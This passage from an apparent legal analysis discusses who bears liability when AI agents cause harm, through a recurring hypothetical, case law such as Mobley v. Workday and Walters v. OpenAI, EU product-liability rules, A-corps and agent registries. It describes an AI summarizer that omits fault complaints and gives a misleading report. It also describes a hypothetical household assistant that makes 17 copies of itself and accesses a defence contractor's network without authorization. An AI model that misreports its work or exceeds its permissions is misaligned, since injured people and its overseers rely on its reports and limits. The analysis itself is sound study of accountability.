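The company would struggle to prove that the developer had committed fraud through the agent's report, because nobody at the developer had seen the complaints or knew what the agent would write. It would do better to look at what the developer's own staff had said. If the developer's brochure promised "complete, verified reviews" after internal tests had shown frequent false reports, the company could base an ordinary fraud claim on the brochure.

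Without such a promise, it would have to show that the developer had been careless. For defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare a language model to a badly designed product rather than a careless author. They would require developers to choose training material carefully, test for errors, filter harmful output and warn users, though a warning would not excuse a poor design. If one firm trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to customers, each firm's duty would depend on its role.

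Such a claim can be hard to win, as one of their examples shows. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT carried warnings that it could be wrong, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. The pump company did believe its agent's report, so it would have a better claim, but similar warnings would still count against it.

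Courts can order a developer to stop a false statement without deciding whether the developer was at fault. In 2026, according to Security Management, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against false claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The court held that free speech rules do not protect such statements. Google said it would appeal. Such an injunction helps when the error is public and likely to recur, but it would not compensate a company for one misleading report.

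In a more ambitious case, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of knowingly testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. These allegations concern what people at OpenAI knew, so the court can consider them without deciding what the models intended.

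### Vendors as legal agents

Derek Mobley says more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied for jobs through Workday's hiring software. He sued Workday itself, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense, because they had delegated applicant screening to it.

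The judge dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his claim that the software had a discriminatory effect, which requires no proof of intent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The claims concern lost job opportunities, so they don't require physical injury.

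*Mobley v. Workday* would not help the pump company's investors much, because liability for securities fraud cannot rest on effects alone. But its reasoning could affect what the company is held to have known. If the firm that supplied the summarizer were the pump company's legal agent, a court might impute to the pump company what the supplier's engineers knew, including that the summarizer tended to drop complaints, even if nobody had told the pump company.

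That result would be surprising for a company that had merely bought software. A supplier that screens job applicants makes a decision that employers would otherwise make themselves, whereas most software suppliers only provide a tool. The argument would be stronger if the supplier ran the whole complaints service and decided which complaints the company saw.

### Product liability and its limits

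Product liability normally requires proof that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker knew about the defect. A patient whose valve failed could therefore sue the pump company without mentioning the AI agent. The missing complaints would matter mainly if the patient sought punitive damages or argued that the company should have issued a warning.

American courts have only begun to apply this law to AI. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* reports that in 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character Technologies, its founders and Google to proceed. Garcia blamed Character Technologies' chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI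 Accountability* advises AI companies to record their test results, which could be crucial to their defence.

These cases concern injury, and when a defective product causes only financial loss, American courts usually limit the buyer to claims under contract law. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over harm from defective AI systems, including financial injury. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

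The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, but only products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The claimant must prove a defect and the harm it caused. A court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, recognized psychological harm, damage to property or the loss of personal data files. The pump company and its investors could not use the directive to recover purely financial losses. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI when someone had been at fault.

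The directive gives companies a strong reason to keep records, because a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and must presume the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The maker may still have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

### Contracts that shift the loss

A company that buys an AI service has usually agreed to terms that limit what it can recover from the vendor. Vendors often disclaim any promise of accuracy and cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the pump company pays $60,000 a year for its summarizer and loses $10 million because of the missing complaints, it could recover at most 0.6 percent of its loss under such a cap.

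The patient never agreed to this contract and can still sue the developer. The European directive also forbids makers to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. But a liability cap between two businesses is usually enforceable. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, or at least the right to audit the software, which WilmerHale recommends, but few small customers have enough bargaining power to do so.

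A cap on a developer's liability can be fair. The developer cannot know whether a customer will use its model to summarize restaurant reviews or reports of injured patients, and its price may be low because it does not take on that risk. But a developer that expects to pay almost nothing for its mistakes has less reason to fix them.

### Connecting an agent to a person

All these rules depend on finding out whose system caused the harm. In July 2026 an expert group, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, concluded that English private law can generally handle accidental harm by AI. According to Blycha and colleagues, the taskforce did not settle how the law should treat agents that carry out many steps on their own, or how to divide responsibility when several firms' systems contribute to the harm.

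Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary household in 2030. An AI assistant asked to improve a slow internet connection creates 17 copies of itself and consults agents built by other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which AI agent authorized the connection.

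One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which would be run by AI systems and owned by humans who must disclose their ownership. It could own property, make contracts and defend lawsuits. Every action would carry a digital certificate identifying the A-corp, and the AI in charge could give other agents narrower permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. Investigators could trace these permissions back to the A-corp and its owner. The A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that one of its agents had exceeded its authority.

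In the household example, the certificates would show who acted but not what anyone intended, which matters because the main federal hacking law punishes *intentional* access without permission. An A-corp might even make knowledge harder to prove. A court can impute employees' knowledge to an ordinary company, but an A-corp might have only an inattentive owner.

Arbel and colleagues would rely less on intent and more on incentives. An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so they expect the agents running an A-corp to avoid behavior that could cost it money. A-corps whose agents did this badly would eventually go bankrupt. The threat of bankruptcy might influence an agent that plans years ahead, but it seems unlikely to influence one that exists for ten minutes to write a safety summary.

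Owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, so an A-corp with $50,000 could pay only 1 percent of a $5 million loss. Courts could sometimes make owners pay more, for instance if the A-corp had started with too little money. Arbel and colleagues are willing to reconsider limited liability if it works badly.

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person and records what that person has authorized. Organizations would refuse to deal with unregistered agents, much as a bank refuses to open an account for an unidentified customer. The rule would also cover agents that employees introduce without permission, copies agents make of themselves, and agents customers send to buy things or complain.

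Blycha and colleagues believe that an organization could adopt this rule immediately, without waiting for others. This is technically possible, but an early adopter would have to turn away almost every customer's agent until registration became common. Those agents might include one trying to report a stuck valve for a hospital.

Registration would give a court better evidence of authority than ordinary access controls do. An agent may be technically able to place a large order even though its owner has authorized it to place only small ones, and a registry could record that limit. In case D, however, everyone already knows which agent omitted the complaints and who deployed it. The registry might show that the agent had permission to leave out duplicates, but not why it left out 14 reports of a valve fault.

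### Comparing the options

| Option | Who pays | What someone must prove | Main defence | Purely financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Deployer or developer | Unreasonable design, maintenance or use | Reasonable care | Covered if the underlying claim covers it |
| Vicarious liability | Deployer | The agent did something wrongful as part of its work | The act was outside that work | Usually covered |
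| AB 316 | Whoever is liable under existing law | Everything existing law requires | Any except that the AI acted autonomously | Apparently covered |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | Large organization, through a fine | An associated person's fraud | Reasonable procedures | Covered, but a fine does not compensate victims |
| EU product liability | Developer or other maker | A defect that caused the harm | Science could not have revealed the defect | Not covered |
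| A-corp | The A-corp, and sometimes its owner | Whatever the underlying claim requires | Whatever existing law allows | Covered if the underlying claim covers it |

The best rule for preventing harm depends on who can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose 5,000 companies use the same model, and each year it hides important information at 1 percent of them, causing an average loss of $1 million at each affected company, or $50 million in total. If the developer can halve the problem for $10 million a year, it should, because that would prevent $25 million in losses.

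An average deployer might also be able to halve its risk by paying someone $20,000 a year to check the agent's work, but this would prevent only $5,000 of expected losses, so the deployer could reasonably decline. A rule that made only negligent deployers pay would then leave most victims without compensation and give the developer little reason to improve the model. Vicarious liability would compensate the victims, but it would give the developer more reason to improve the model only if deployers could pass the cost on to it, which liability caps often prevent.

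The pump company has more to lose than an average deployer. If its expected loss from a hidden fault is $20 million, the same check is worth $100,000 a year and is clearly justified. The company also chose the agent's target, which the developer could not see. Developers should therefore bear more of the responsibility for a general tendency to give false reports, and deployers should bear more for targets, permissions and checks.

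Strict liability is the most generous rule for victims, but under it a careful company pays as much as a careless one for the same harm. Blycha and colleagues warn that it could discourage companies from using agents at all if they had no practical way to manage or insure against the risk. That concern is a reason to limit strict liability to serious harms.

The rules also give companies different incentives to keep records. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the claimant has to prove carelessness, so a company with poor controls may benefit from having few logs. Under strict liability, the logs may not affect whether the company is liable, though it might need them to recover money from the developer. A defence of reasonable procedures encourages record-keeping more, because the company has to prove what it did. In case D, it would need to produce the agent's target, the tests it ran before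 setting that target, and evidence that someone had checked what the agent was leaving out.
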